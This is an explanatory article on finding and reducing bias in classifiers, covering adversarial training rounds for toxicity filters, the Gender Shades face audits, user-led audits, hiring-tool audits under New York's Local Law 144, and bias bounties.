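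Adding HateCheck cases to the training data may also have created a new fault. Of the 21 added cases that contained the phrase "all immigrants", 17 were hateful, and the classifier came to flag the phrase by itself. The team noticed this by removing words from a training example for as long as the model remained confident, which left only the words its decision depended on. Röttger and colleagues had suggested writing training examples that resemble the tests a model fails, but warned that this could introduce new biases. Training on the test cases themselves also means that a high score on them proves very little.

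### Whether the gains reach ordinary users

Unlike most people who post comments, the reviewers in these studies try hard to produce unusual ones. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) compared models trained on two sets of 3,000 offensive messages. Crowdworkers wrote the first set over three rounds, and each message got past the current classifier. Others wrote the second set without a classifier to beat.

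| F1 for offensive messages | Original classifier | With ordinary messages | With adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Messages written to fool a classifier | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero on the adversarial messages by design, because a message counted as adversarial only if that classifier had missed it. Training on adversarial messages instead of ordinary ones made the classifier much harder to fool but lowered its scores on the other two tests by about four points.

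On the Wikipedia comments, the classifier trained on adversarial messages caught 86% of the offensive ones, compared with 82% for the original classifier. But its false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, rose from 15% to 29%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about two and a half times as many harmless comments as the original. Training on ordinary messages instead increased the number of wrongly flagged comments by about a quarter.

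Such an increase can worsen residual bias even if it raises every group's rate by the same proportion. In the example with groups A and B, multiplying both false positive rates by 2.5 would raise group A's from 8.6% to about 21% and group B's from 2.2% to about 5.5%, widening the gap from 6 percentage points to nearly 16.

The likely cause is that Dinan and colleagues gave crowdworkers points only for offensive messages that the classifier missed, so nobody was looking for harmless messages that it flagged. The harmless examples that the researchers added came from friendly small talk, which doesn't teach a classifier much about heated but acceptable arguments. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators looked for both kinds of mistake, and their last model did about equally well on both. Rewarding reviewers for finding wrongful flags should help repeated rounds reduce them.

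Two careful comparisons come from other language tasks. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either normally or adversarially, with a bonus for each question that a model answered wrongly. Base pay and training set size were the same for both methods. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a broad set of outside tests. One model did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions, by more than 10 points on six of them.

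The bonus had changed what people wrote. In two samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", but only 50 of those that fooled the model did, perhaps because the model was good at answering questions about dates. A training set made only from questions that fooled the model can therefore lack common cases. Kaushik and colleagues found that a random selection of the adversarial writers' questions, including unsuccessful attempts, generally made better training data than the successful ones alone. Combining adversarial questions with the original data also reduced the harm. Both precautions are easy to take when training a comment filter.

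*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reported a more favorable result after many more rounds. The models had to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. Crowdworkers wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds, either normally or to fool a model that the researchers kept updating. Training on the ordinary statements gave better results for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on the adversarial statements made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, on a test that experts had written without trying to fool a model. It was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people.

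Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial examples better value, because the gains from ordinary data leveled off early. But all the statements concerned the same ten passages, and the adversarial data gave no advantage on outside datasets.

These results suggest that a developer with money for only a few rounds should spend much of it on ordinary comments. Adversarial examples are more likely to be worthwhile in a longer project, particularly if the reviewers cover the kinds of comment that the filter will receive in use. Either way, the developer has to check the filter on ordinary comments after every round, because the reviewers' success rate can fall even while wrongful flags rise.

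### What a small pool misses

Adversarial reviewing takes training and time, so groups of reviewers are often small. Vidgen and colleagues used 20 annotators because of the cost of training them and the need to protect their welfare. They paid £16 an hour and held daily meetings.

Fourteen of the 20 annotators identified as white, four as Middle Eastern, and two as having more than one ethnicity. Black people were the most frequent target, in 2,278 of the hateful entries, yet at most two of the annotators can have been Black. The others had to imagine what a Black reader would find hateful, much as the out-group annotators in ModelCitizens did. Just over half of the annotators had been targets of online abuse, which probably helped, though experiencing abuse aimed at one group doesn't make someone an expert on abuse aimed at another.

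The models also learned the annotators' habits. In the second round, with only ten annotators, the model did well on test entries by people whose other entries were in its training data. When the team held back all the entries by certain annotators, performance dropped substantially. From then on, about half of each test set came from people who had no entries in the training data.

The team discovered another shortcut by talking with the annotators. Some had repeated the same sentence with different groups in it, partly to cover every group, and the model quickly learned the pattern. The team banned these templates. Even 100 entries about a group may contain only a few ideas about how people attack it.

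Testing with people outside the pool can expose such gaps, but only if they bring different experience.

### When to stop

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes mathematically whether more rounds of testing and retraining keep helping. In the simplest case, each new model correctly classifies all its training data, including every example that reviewers found earlier models got wrong. No two models then make the same mistake, so a majority vote of any three is always right.

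Real training leaves some errors. If each model gets a share ε of its training distribution wrong, three rounds and a majority vote can reduce the error to the order of ε², provided the original data resembles the comments that matter. An error of 10% might fall to around 1%, give or take a constant factor. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases rounds beyond the third bring no guaranteed progress, because later models lose what earlier ones had learned. Their simulations on two widely used datasets suggested that this can happen in practice. Running several sets of rounds and combining them can reduce the error to the order of ε³, but this is much harder to organize.

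The guarantee applies only to a vote among all the models, but Dinan et al. and Vidgen et al. reported results for single models.

Wrong or disputed labels cause more trouble because they remain after retraining fixes the filter's real mistakes. Suppose a filter disagrees with the labels on 100 comments, of which 50 are its own mistakes and 50 have bad labels. If retraining fixes 40 of the real mistakes, 60 disagreements remain, and 50 of them, or 83%, are bad labels. The next round will then train the filter mostly on labelling errors. Shirali and colleagues show that rounds concentrate on mislabelled examples in this way. A comment that splits annotators three to two has much the same effect, because some of them will see an error whichever label the filter gives it.

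Wallace and colleagues stopped when scores on held-out data leveled off. A sensible stopping rule for a comment filter would also check whether wrongful flags are rising for any group in a fixed holdout set of ordinary comments, and whether new annotators, including members of the group concerned, still agree that the newly found errors are errors. If they don't agree, the developers have to decide what the filter is for, because another round of testing and retraining won't settle that question.

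A classifier that has stopped improving may still need testing when its use changes. In the study by Dinan and colleagues, crowdworkers' average score against the classifier fell from 4.6 points out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. The researchers then let the crowdworkers reply within a conversation, where context can make an innocent sentence cruel, and the average rose to 2.9.

### Language models as reviewers

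Language models can write and label test cases much faster than people can. OpenAI used GPT-3 to write the first training examples for categories such as self-harm, because few real ones were available. Small batches of this text improved the classifier when people reviewed them. But the classifier got worse when Markov and colleagues added a large batch and took the labels from the instructions given to GPT-3, without human checks. They suspect that noise in these labels was the cause.

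Newer models make fewer mistakes, but even a capable model can be biased in one direction. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, tended to agree with the stricter annotators of the Moroccan comments. If the same model writes the tests, labels them and checks the result, its threshold will be treated as correct at every step.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) deals with the related problem of bias in language models that judge which of two AI-written answers people would prefer. These judges can favor an answer because of its position or length, or because a model from their own family wrote it. This last bias is a reason to be cautious about letting a model review a comment filter built from a closely related model, although the study doesn't cover such filters.

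It also explains mathematically why someone may need to specify which group of comparisons to check for errors. Suppose a judge always gives the first answer a 50% chance of being the one people prefer, and people do prefer it half of the time. The judge is perfectly calibrated overall, but people might prefer the first answer every time in one fifth of the comparisons and 37.5% of the time in the rest. The proposed correction can find some groups like this without help if its data contains traces of the judge's errors. Without those traces, the error can remain. Naming the group lets the method correct for it directly.

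Reviewers who know from experience that a filter mishandles reclaimed slurs can name that problem, even if they write only a handful of examples and a language model writes the next thousand. Correcting the filter also depends on human judgments, so people still have to label enough cases from the affected group to show which way the model errs.

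## Outside audits of classifiers in use

Reviewers who help a developer retrain a classifier see only what the developer chooses to show them, and the developer can ignore what they find. Auditors don't need anyone's permission to test a product already on sale and publish the results. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes an audit as "systematically probing those systems and measuring their outputs" without access to their internals (quoted in Scheffler, 2026, *Opening AI’s black box*).

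An audit of this kind usually goes like this:

1. The auditors collect test cases with known answers, including enough from each group they want to compare.
2. They send the cases to the product as an ordinary customer would, and record its answers.
3. They calculate the error rate for each group.
4. They show the company the results, give it time to respond, and then publish them under the company's name.
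5. Some months later, they run the same cases through the current version.

The auditors can measure unequal error rates this way but can only guess at the cause. The journalists who analyzed Amsterdam's welfare check had more information. Auditors also have to record when they ran each test, because a company can change its product without notice, as Jigsaw did when it retrained Perspective.

### Gender Shades

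The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold Face++. None of the companies reported in their documentation how accurate their product was on existing test sets.

Those test sets wouldn't have revealed much anyway. One released by the US government included 500 people, of whom 79.6% had lighter skin and only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, too few to reliably estimate an error rate for that group.

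Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments have many women and whose people mostly have either very dark or very light skin. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers classed the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, or about 270 people.

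In the spring of 2017, the three products classified 88% to 94% of all the faces correctly, which a company could easily present as good enough. But their error rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women accounted for more than 60% of each product's mistakes. For women with the darkest of the six skin types, MIT News reported error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% on two of the products, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

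The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is the false discovery rate. But the published figures are consistent with each other only if the error rate is the share of each group's faces that the product misclassified. By that measure, IBM's product misclassified about one in three darker-skinned women as men.

Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that the quality of the African parliaments' photographs didn't fully explain the gap. They examined the results for the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included people of many skin tones. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on the portraits of men or lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. They left open whether the errors came from skin color itself or from facial features and styles that were rare in the training data.

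### The second round

Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed their method of disclosure from computer security, where researchers usually warn a company about a flaw before telling the public. They sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed in December 2017, then published the results with the names in February 2018. All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months.

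In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018. They also tested classifiers from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Fall in percentage points | Error on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 19.3 | 0.0% |
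| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 30.4 | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 17.7 | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37% | – | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.50% | – | 0.0% |

Raji and Buolamwini report that error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7% to 30.4%, and the table shows that these are percentage points. In relative terms, Microsoft removed 93% of its errors on this group, Face++ 88% and IBM 51%. IBM's product still misclassified about 46 of these women, and Microsoft's about four.

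The companies improved accuracy for some groups without giving it up for others. Errors on lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly, and each company's overall error rate fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. Much of the gap in these products existed because the companies hadn't done the work to reduce it, although unequal base rates do force a trade-off between some measures of fairness.

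IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women for its new version, using its own replica of the test set. This was lower than the auditors' figure mostly because IBM counted only the answers in which its product had at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will see an error rate closer to 17%. IBM's figure also doesn't show how often a strict cut-off leaves people without an answer. This would probably happen more often to darker-skinned women, because in the 2017 test the product's confidence was nearly 100% for lighter-skinned people and much lower for darker-skinned women.

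### How much the audit explains

The companies in the first audit improved, while the two companies added in the second had large gaps about 15 months after the first test of the others. Nobody assigned the companies at random, so the two added companies are not a true control group. Buolamwini and Gebru chose Microsoft and IBM partly for their market share, and Face++ to see whether a Chinese product would behave differently. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was promoting Rekognition to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. Without a 2017 test of Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell whether they were also improving.

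There is better evidence that the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. According to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), an IBM representative spoke of "a very fruitful relationship" that had informed the company's later work. Kairos, which the audit had not named, knew about it and publicly took it seriously, but still had a 22.5% error rate six months after publication. Kairos is only one company, but its case fits the view that companies respond more to being named than to learning about a problem in their industry.

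Amazon reacted with hostility to the second audit, then released a new version of its classifier. In October 2019, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Amazon and Microsoft again, along with Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. The test used 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, with 20 celebrities for each combination of gender and skin tone.

| Gap between the best and worst group | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
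|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling gender | 0.25 points | 0.50 points | 19.10 points |
| Estimating age | 29.47 points | 29.10 points | 11.21 points |

Before the second round, a company could also have tuned its product to the parliamentary portraits without improving it for anyone else. The auditors hadn't given the companies the portraits, but the 2018 paper contained enough information to rebuild the set, as IBM did. The new photographs suggest that Microsoft's improvement was real. The gender test's worst results were for darker-skinned women, with 400 photographs, so a gap of 0.25 percentage points amounts to one photograph. But the celebrities in the new photographs may be an easy case, since these companies also train their products to recognize famous people by name.

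The results for age estimation are less encouraging. Microsoft's and Amazon's products did far worse on darker-skinned women than on their best group, and Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the task that an audit measures. The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it, because nobody had measured the age gap before the audits. All three products also estimated age poorly, placing between 55% and 74% of people within eight years of their true age.

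The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also found disparities in a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. It tested 189 algorithms and found that wrong matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. *Two-Face* (2021) altered photographs before sending them to commercial products, and found the largest disparities at Amazon and Face++ when the pictures were made to look like newsprint. Microsoft's product had no gender disparity on one of the two photo collections tested. Tests on clear portraits evidently don't reveal how a product will treat people in poor-quality pictures, which matters if the police use it on security video.

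### What became of the products

IBM left the facial recognition market in June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States. Microsoft said that it wouldn't sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. It later announced that it would retire the features that infer gender, age and emotion, and gave existing customers until June 30, 2023 to stop using them. So Microsoft's product, which had shown the most impressive improvement, no longer offers the function that the auditors tested.

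Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year in 2020, and FedScoop reports that the company then extended the pause indefinitely. It is unclear how Amazon applies the pause to federal agencies such as the FBI. Amazon still sells image analysis in 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Image*.

We can't credit an audit alone for decisions that companies made during a national protest movement. Still, campaigners and senators had cited *Gender Shades* in letters about police use of the technology, and the debate had moved from how accurate the products were to who should be allowed to use them. Raji and colleagues point out that labelling gender can be harmful even when the product is accurate, because it leaves out people who are neither male nor female. An audit that compares error rates doesn't assess whether the task itself is acceptable, so a company can pass it by performing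 an objectionable task equally accurately for every group.

Attempts to fix a classifier's bias can also cause harm. IBM collected pictures of a million faces from the photo site Flickr to study their diversity. The pictures' licenses allowed reuse, but neither the people who uploaded them nor the people in them had agreed to take part in facial recognition research.

### Audits by ordinary users

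Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups to compare. Expert auditors without the relevant experience may not know where to look, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), and some failures appear only when people use a product in ways experts didn't anticipate. Users sometimes notice such failures within days of a release.

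*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) studied several cases in which users investigated a problem together, including complaints about Twitter's photo-cropping tool. These efforts tend to begin when one person notices something odd and tells others. The group then proposes explanations and tests them, and in the best case the company fixes the problem. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that major technology companies have changed algorithms or stopped using them as a result of such efforts. But people remember the successes, and there is no count of the complaints that led to no change.

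A handful of striking examples is also easy for a company to dismiss as bad luck. To show a pattern, users would normally have to label thousands of the classifier's outputs. Lam and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, built a tool called IndieLabel that reduces this work, and tried it on Perspective:

1. A user rates a small number of comments for toxicity.
2. The tool compares these ratings with those of individual annotators in the classifier's training data, and predicts how the user would rate all the other comments. This is collaborative filtering, the technique that online shops use to recommend what people with similar tastes have bought.
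3. It shows the topics on which the predicted ratings differ most from Perspective's scores, with examples of likely errors.
4. The user looks through the examples and writes a report.

Suppose a lesbian user rates three veiled insults as toxic, and a few annotators in the training data rated them the same way. The tool will predict her ratings of other comments from theirs, and it might then show her a hundred more insults that Perspective doesn't flag, so that she finds a pattern after rating only a few comments.

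Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that formal audits had already identified and others that had received less attention, such as Perspective's failure to flag veiled forms of hate. Stanford HAI says nobody had flagged the latter before, a stronger claim than the paper's "underreported". Researchers already knew that toxicity classifiers were weak on subtle abuse, but it is still impressive that untrained people reached the same conclusion with a tool that was new to them.

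Most of the ratings in a user's report are the tool's predictions, so the user has to check enough of them to be sure that the pattern is real. The predictions will be poor if no annotator in the training data shares the user's views, which is most likely for groups that developers left out when they recruited annotators. The tool also needs each annotator's separate labels, which many companies don't keep or won't release. A classifier isn't necessarily wrong when its score differs from one user's opinion, so a report is more convincing if other people from the same group independently reach similar conclusions.

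AVID's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* says that discoveries of harms by users remain "far too rare", mainly because people lack the skills, time and resources to investigate. Some newer projects start with a particular community instead of individual volunteers. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes work with educators in Hawaiʻi to design auditing tools for the harms that matter there. It notes that companies often recruit user auditors through crowdwork websites, which may not produce the most useful results. *MonitrLLM* (2026) adapts the idea to general-purpose language models. It collects people's real conversations with a model, along with their goals and whether they think they achieved them, so that a community can look for patterns in the model failures it encounters. This suits a chatbot better than a fixed test set because users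 ask for so many different things.

Users who audit a classifier still depend on the company that runs it to act on what they find. IndieLabel's testers examined Perspective, and its owner won't be able to repair it once it closes.

### Audits that the law requires

Job applicants are in a weaker position than people who post comments, because they usually see only their own rejection and can't compare it with anyone else's. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, tries to solve this by letting employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit, but the law doesn't require any particular result.

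The law requiring employers to publish audits of their hiring tools has not worked well. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, a problem known as null compliance. If an employer publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law or decided that the law doesn't apply.

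Even when an employer does publish an audit, the calculation may hide what applicants most need to know. American regulators look for adverse impact, which means that an employer selects one group much less often than another. They divide the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and call the result the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.8 fails what is known as the four-fifths rule. The difference must also be too large to attribute to chance, which regulators judge with the formula

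z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A value of at least 1.96 in either direction counts as significant.

Suppose an employer uses a tool for two jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 White applicants.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ White rate |
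|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.40 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails for each job separately, even though the combined result looks perfect. The failure is clear for the finance job, where the ratio is 0.60 and z is 2.9. For the warehouse job, White applicants are the ones at a disadvantage.

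Combining results across jobs can also hide a disparity when no other job has an opposite one. Suppose ten jobs each have 100 Black and 100 White applicants. For nine of the jobs, the tool recommends 57 Black and 60 White applicants, and for the tenth it recommends 30 and 60. The combined ratio is 543 ÷ 600, or about 0.9, which passes comfortably because the small gaps in nine jobs dilute the large gap in the tenth.

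### Four million job applications

Bommasani and colleagues found this in the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each job, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the results of at least 50 current employees from those of people chosen at random from its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. It recommended those who scored above 0.5, and employers were unlikely to consider anyone else.

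The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all the records, the tool's recommendations pass the four-fifths rule. It recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest ratio, between the Black and White rates, is 0.90. The company's own researchers had reported similar results.

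The researchers then examined each position separately, in line with American guidelines on employment discrimination. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions with enough data and against Asian applicants in 5.32%, compared with under 1% for Hispanic and White applicants. About 26% of applications from Black people were for positions where the tool disadvantaged them. If the tool had recommended applicants of every race in those positions as often as it recommended the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

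The problem was more common in some kinds of work than in others:

| Type of work | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact against Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 48 | 8 (16.7%) |
| Management | 34 | 5 (14.7%) |
| Business and finance | 115 | 16 (13.9%) |
| Office support | 41 | 3 (7.3%) |
| Sales | 64 | 2 (3.1%) |

Combining the positions within any one of these types of work brings the ratio back above 0.8. The ranking is approximate because more than half of the positions had no recorded type and some of the numbers are small.

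In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the result with the example of a model that favors a group for warehouse jobs and disfavors it for finance jobs, which she called "roughly the pattern we found". The figures suggest that dilution mattered more than this kind of cancellation. If large disparities in opposite directions had canceled out, many positions should have had adverse impact against White applicants, but only 0.5% did.

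Checking hundreds of positions will turn up some failures by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues used a stricter standard that keeps the expected share of false alarms among their findings to 5%. Without it, the figure for Black applicants would have been 17.6% of positions. Missing data is a bigger concern, because about 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race. The researchers expect their totals to be too low as a result. The number of people affected probably is too low, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who state their race score differently from those who don't.

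The impact ratio compares how often the tool recommends people in different groups. It doesn't measure how often the tool rejects people who would have done the job well, and the researchers had no information about that. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't by itself prove that an employer broke the law. The data end in 2022 and cover only one company, which used games. Tools that read résumés may behave differently.

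The result is worrying because pymetrics had tried to prevent it. The company aimed to remove bias from every model before release, and outside researchers it paid had looked at seven models and confirmed that the training method included a constraint against adverse impact. But the applicants for a real job may not resemble the people on whom a company tests its model, so an audit before release can't replace an audit of the model's actual decisions.

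Auditing each position separately would still miss some harm. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the tool rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some models served several employers, and all the models reused the same game results for up to 330 days. In a simulation, applicants had to try 25 positions instead of 10 to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%. The researchers compared these results with an earlier study that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, where rejections did look independent. But the fictitious applicants were about equally well qualified. Real applicants differ, and weaker ones would be rejected more often even by unrelated employers, so shared software may explain only part of the pattern.

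### Rules that are still changing

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors calculate impact ratios for each position. New York's guidance appears to do the opposite, since it lets a company that sells hiring tools give an auditor data from several employers, and its example merges all the data before calculating the ratios. A tool with pymetrics's results could therefore receive a reassuring audit under the city's rules.

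The legal basis for such audits has become less certain. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, calls into question the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. Private lawsuits continue, including one by Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker who is suing Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that companies using Workday's software passed him over for more than 100 positions. Dunham reports that the judge ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. Bana thinks most of the legal risk still lies with the companies that do the hiring.

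California is trying to regulate AI auditors. Belsky (2026), in *California creates independent AI auditors*, reported in October that two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, were central to the state's effort to establish independent oversight of AI in workplaces, and that people were already asking who would oversee the auditors. The question is fair because an auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to choose the calculation more favorable to that company.

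The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as managing risks and keeping records. Bommasani and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the date these duties begin, as the original law provided, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, possibly until December 2027. The Act lets companies that make hiring systems assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

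None of these rules gives researchers the kind of access that made the hiring study possible. The company had agreed to share its records and could not veto the findings. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing records, or from asking applicants about their race. They suggest that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU already does with very large online platforms.

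## Bias bounties and the repair of a trained model

An auditor who finds a fault in a company's classifier has to wait for the company to fix it. A bias bounty is an open contest that pays outsiders to find unequal performance, and sometimes to repair it. It is modeled on bug bounties, in which software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Most bias bounties so far have paid for reports or new models. Researchers have also designed a bounty in which entrants submit repairs to an existing model and a program installs or rejects each one, but they have tried it only with students.

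### Twitter's photo-cropping contest

In September 2020, a Twitter user showed that the site's photo previews kept cutting Barack Obama out of a picture he shared with a white politician. Twitter used a saliency model, which estimates how likely people are to look at each point in a picture, and cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. Although not strictly a classifier, this system also turned scores into a decision, in this case about who stayed in the picture. According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the company's own tests confirmed that the model treated some people unfairly. Twitter began showing ordinary photos uncropped on phones in May 2021.

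The contest opened on July 30, 2021, and lasted a week. Twitter shared the model and the cropping code, and recruited four judges. According to Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, entrants described a harm, supplied code that reproduced it, and suggested their own score. A harm from ordinary pictures earned more points than one that required a doctored picture, and stereotyping earned more than damage to someone's reputation. The judges then multiplied the points by factors such as the severity of the harm and the number of people affected.

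More than 30 individuals and teams entered, and five won prizes.

| Prize | Amount | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The model favored slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces |
| Second | $1,000 | In group photos, it rarely chose people with white hair |
| Third | $500 | In memes, it favored English over Arabic script |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It favored emojis with lighter skin |
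| Most generalizable | $1,000 | Adding a border to a picture prevents the crop |

The winner of Twitter's bias bounty altered faces to raise their scores and looked at what had changed. Other entries covered veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities, whom Twitter's own analysis had not considered. At the awards ceremony, Kendra Clarke of the company's ethics team said that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year". Kayser-Bril points out in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that the $7,000 prize fund was about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and that some 25 entrants got nothing.

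A contest like this can evidently find many problems in a week. But the scoring gave entrants a reason to neglect small groups such as trans people, because a harm scored higher if it affected more users. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, criticized this and also objected that Twitter gave no reward to the users who had first complained.

The contest didn't repair the model either. Twitter concluded that the model had probably learned many of its biases from recordings of where people look, and said it would use the scoring system in its own risk assessments. Twitter had started to abandon automatic cropping before the contest, so that decision wasn't a result of the entrants' work.

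### Submitting a repair

Twitter's judges had to read every entry, and an entry gave engineers nothing they could install. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, proposed a contest that avoids both problems:

1. An entrant submits two programs, *g* and *h*. For any input, *g* decides whether it belongs to a certain subgroup, and *h* predicts its category.
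2. The organizers run both programs on a holdout set that entrants can't see. They measure μ, the subgroup's share of the data, and Δ, the current model's error rate in the subgroup minus *h*'s error rate there.
3. If μ × Δ is large enough, they accept the pair. The updated model uses *h* inside the subgroup and the old model everywhere else.
4. The next entrant has to improve on the updated model.

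The subgroup can be anything a program can recognize, such as women in a census file or comments that contain a reclaimed slur. Patching doesn't require retraining the old model or seeing inside it, so a publisher could patch a filter it rents from another company, as long as it had labelled comments to test the patches on.

It is easy to prove that an accepted repair lowers the overall error. Write E_in for the old model's error rate inside the subgroup and E_out for its error rate outside. Then

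old error = (1 − μ) × E_out + μ × E_in

The update changes nothing outside the subgroup, and inside it the error rate falls by Δ. So

new error = (1 − μ) × E_out + μ × (E_in − Δ) = **old error − μΔ**

Suppose a subgroup makes up 5% of the data, and *h* cuts its error rate from 30% to 10%. The overall error rate falls by 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or one percentage point. Of 10,000 comments, 500 belong to the subgroup, and the number of those misclassified falls from 150 to 50.

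The same formula limits how long the contest can last. If every accepted repair lowers the overall error by at least ε, then T repairs lower it by at least Tε. The error rate starts at 100% or less and can't fall below zero, so T can't exceed 1/ε. For ε = 0.02, the contest can accept at most 50 repairs. The example filter for groups A and B makes 160 mistakes in 2,000 comments, an error rate of 8%, so it can accept at most four repairs of that size.

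This also limits what the organizers have to pay. If they offer $1,000 for each percentage point of overall error removed, repairing the example filter can't cost more than about $8,000. But a prize proportional to μΔ has the same drawback as Twitter's scoring, since an equally good repair for a group half the size earns half as much.

Globus-Harris and colleagues require *h* as well as *g* because some errors are unavoidable. Without *h*, an entrant could claim a prize for discovering that a face classifier does badly on blurry photos, which may be impossible to classify. A working *h* proves that improvement is possible. But the requirement makes it harder for people who can't program to take part. The researchers suggest building an interface where entrants pick out examples of a problem and the software trains *g* and *h* automatically.

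The method aims for the lowest possible error for each group rather than equal error rates, so it avoids the trade-offs that unequal base rates create between measures of fairness. If no pair (*g*, *h*) can improve a model, that model is Bayes optimal, meaning that nothing could predict better from the same information. In practice, a contest ends when entrants stop finding improvements, but they may not have looked hard enough.

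A group may not want every repair that lowers its error rate. The example filter wrongly flags 60 of group A's comments and misses 60 toxic ones. An *h* that wrongly flags 90 and misses 10 makes 100 mistakes instead of 120, so it counts as an improvement, but it blocks 50% more harmless comments. The organizers can prevent this by weighting the mistakes, since the proof works for any measure of loss between 0 and 1. If a wrongful flag counts as 1 and a missed toxic comment as 0.5, the total rises from 90 to 95 and the repair is rejected.

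### Testing the repair on a holdout set

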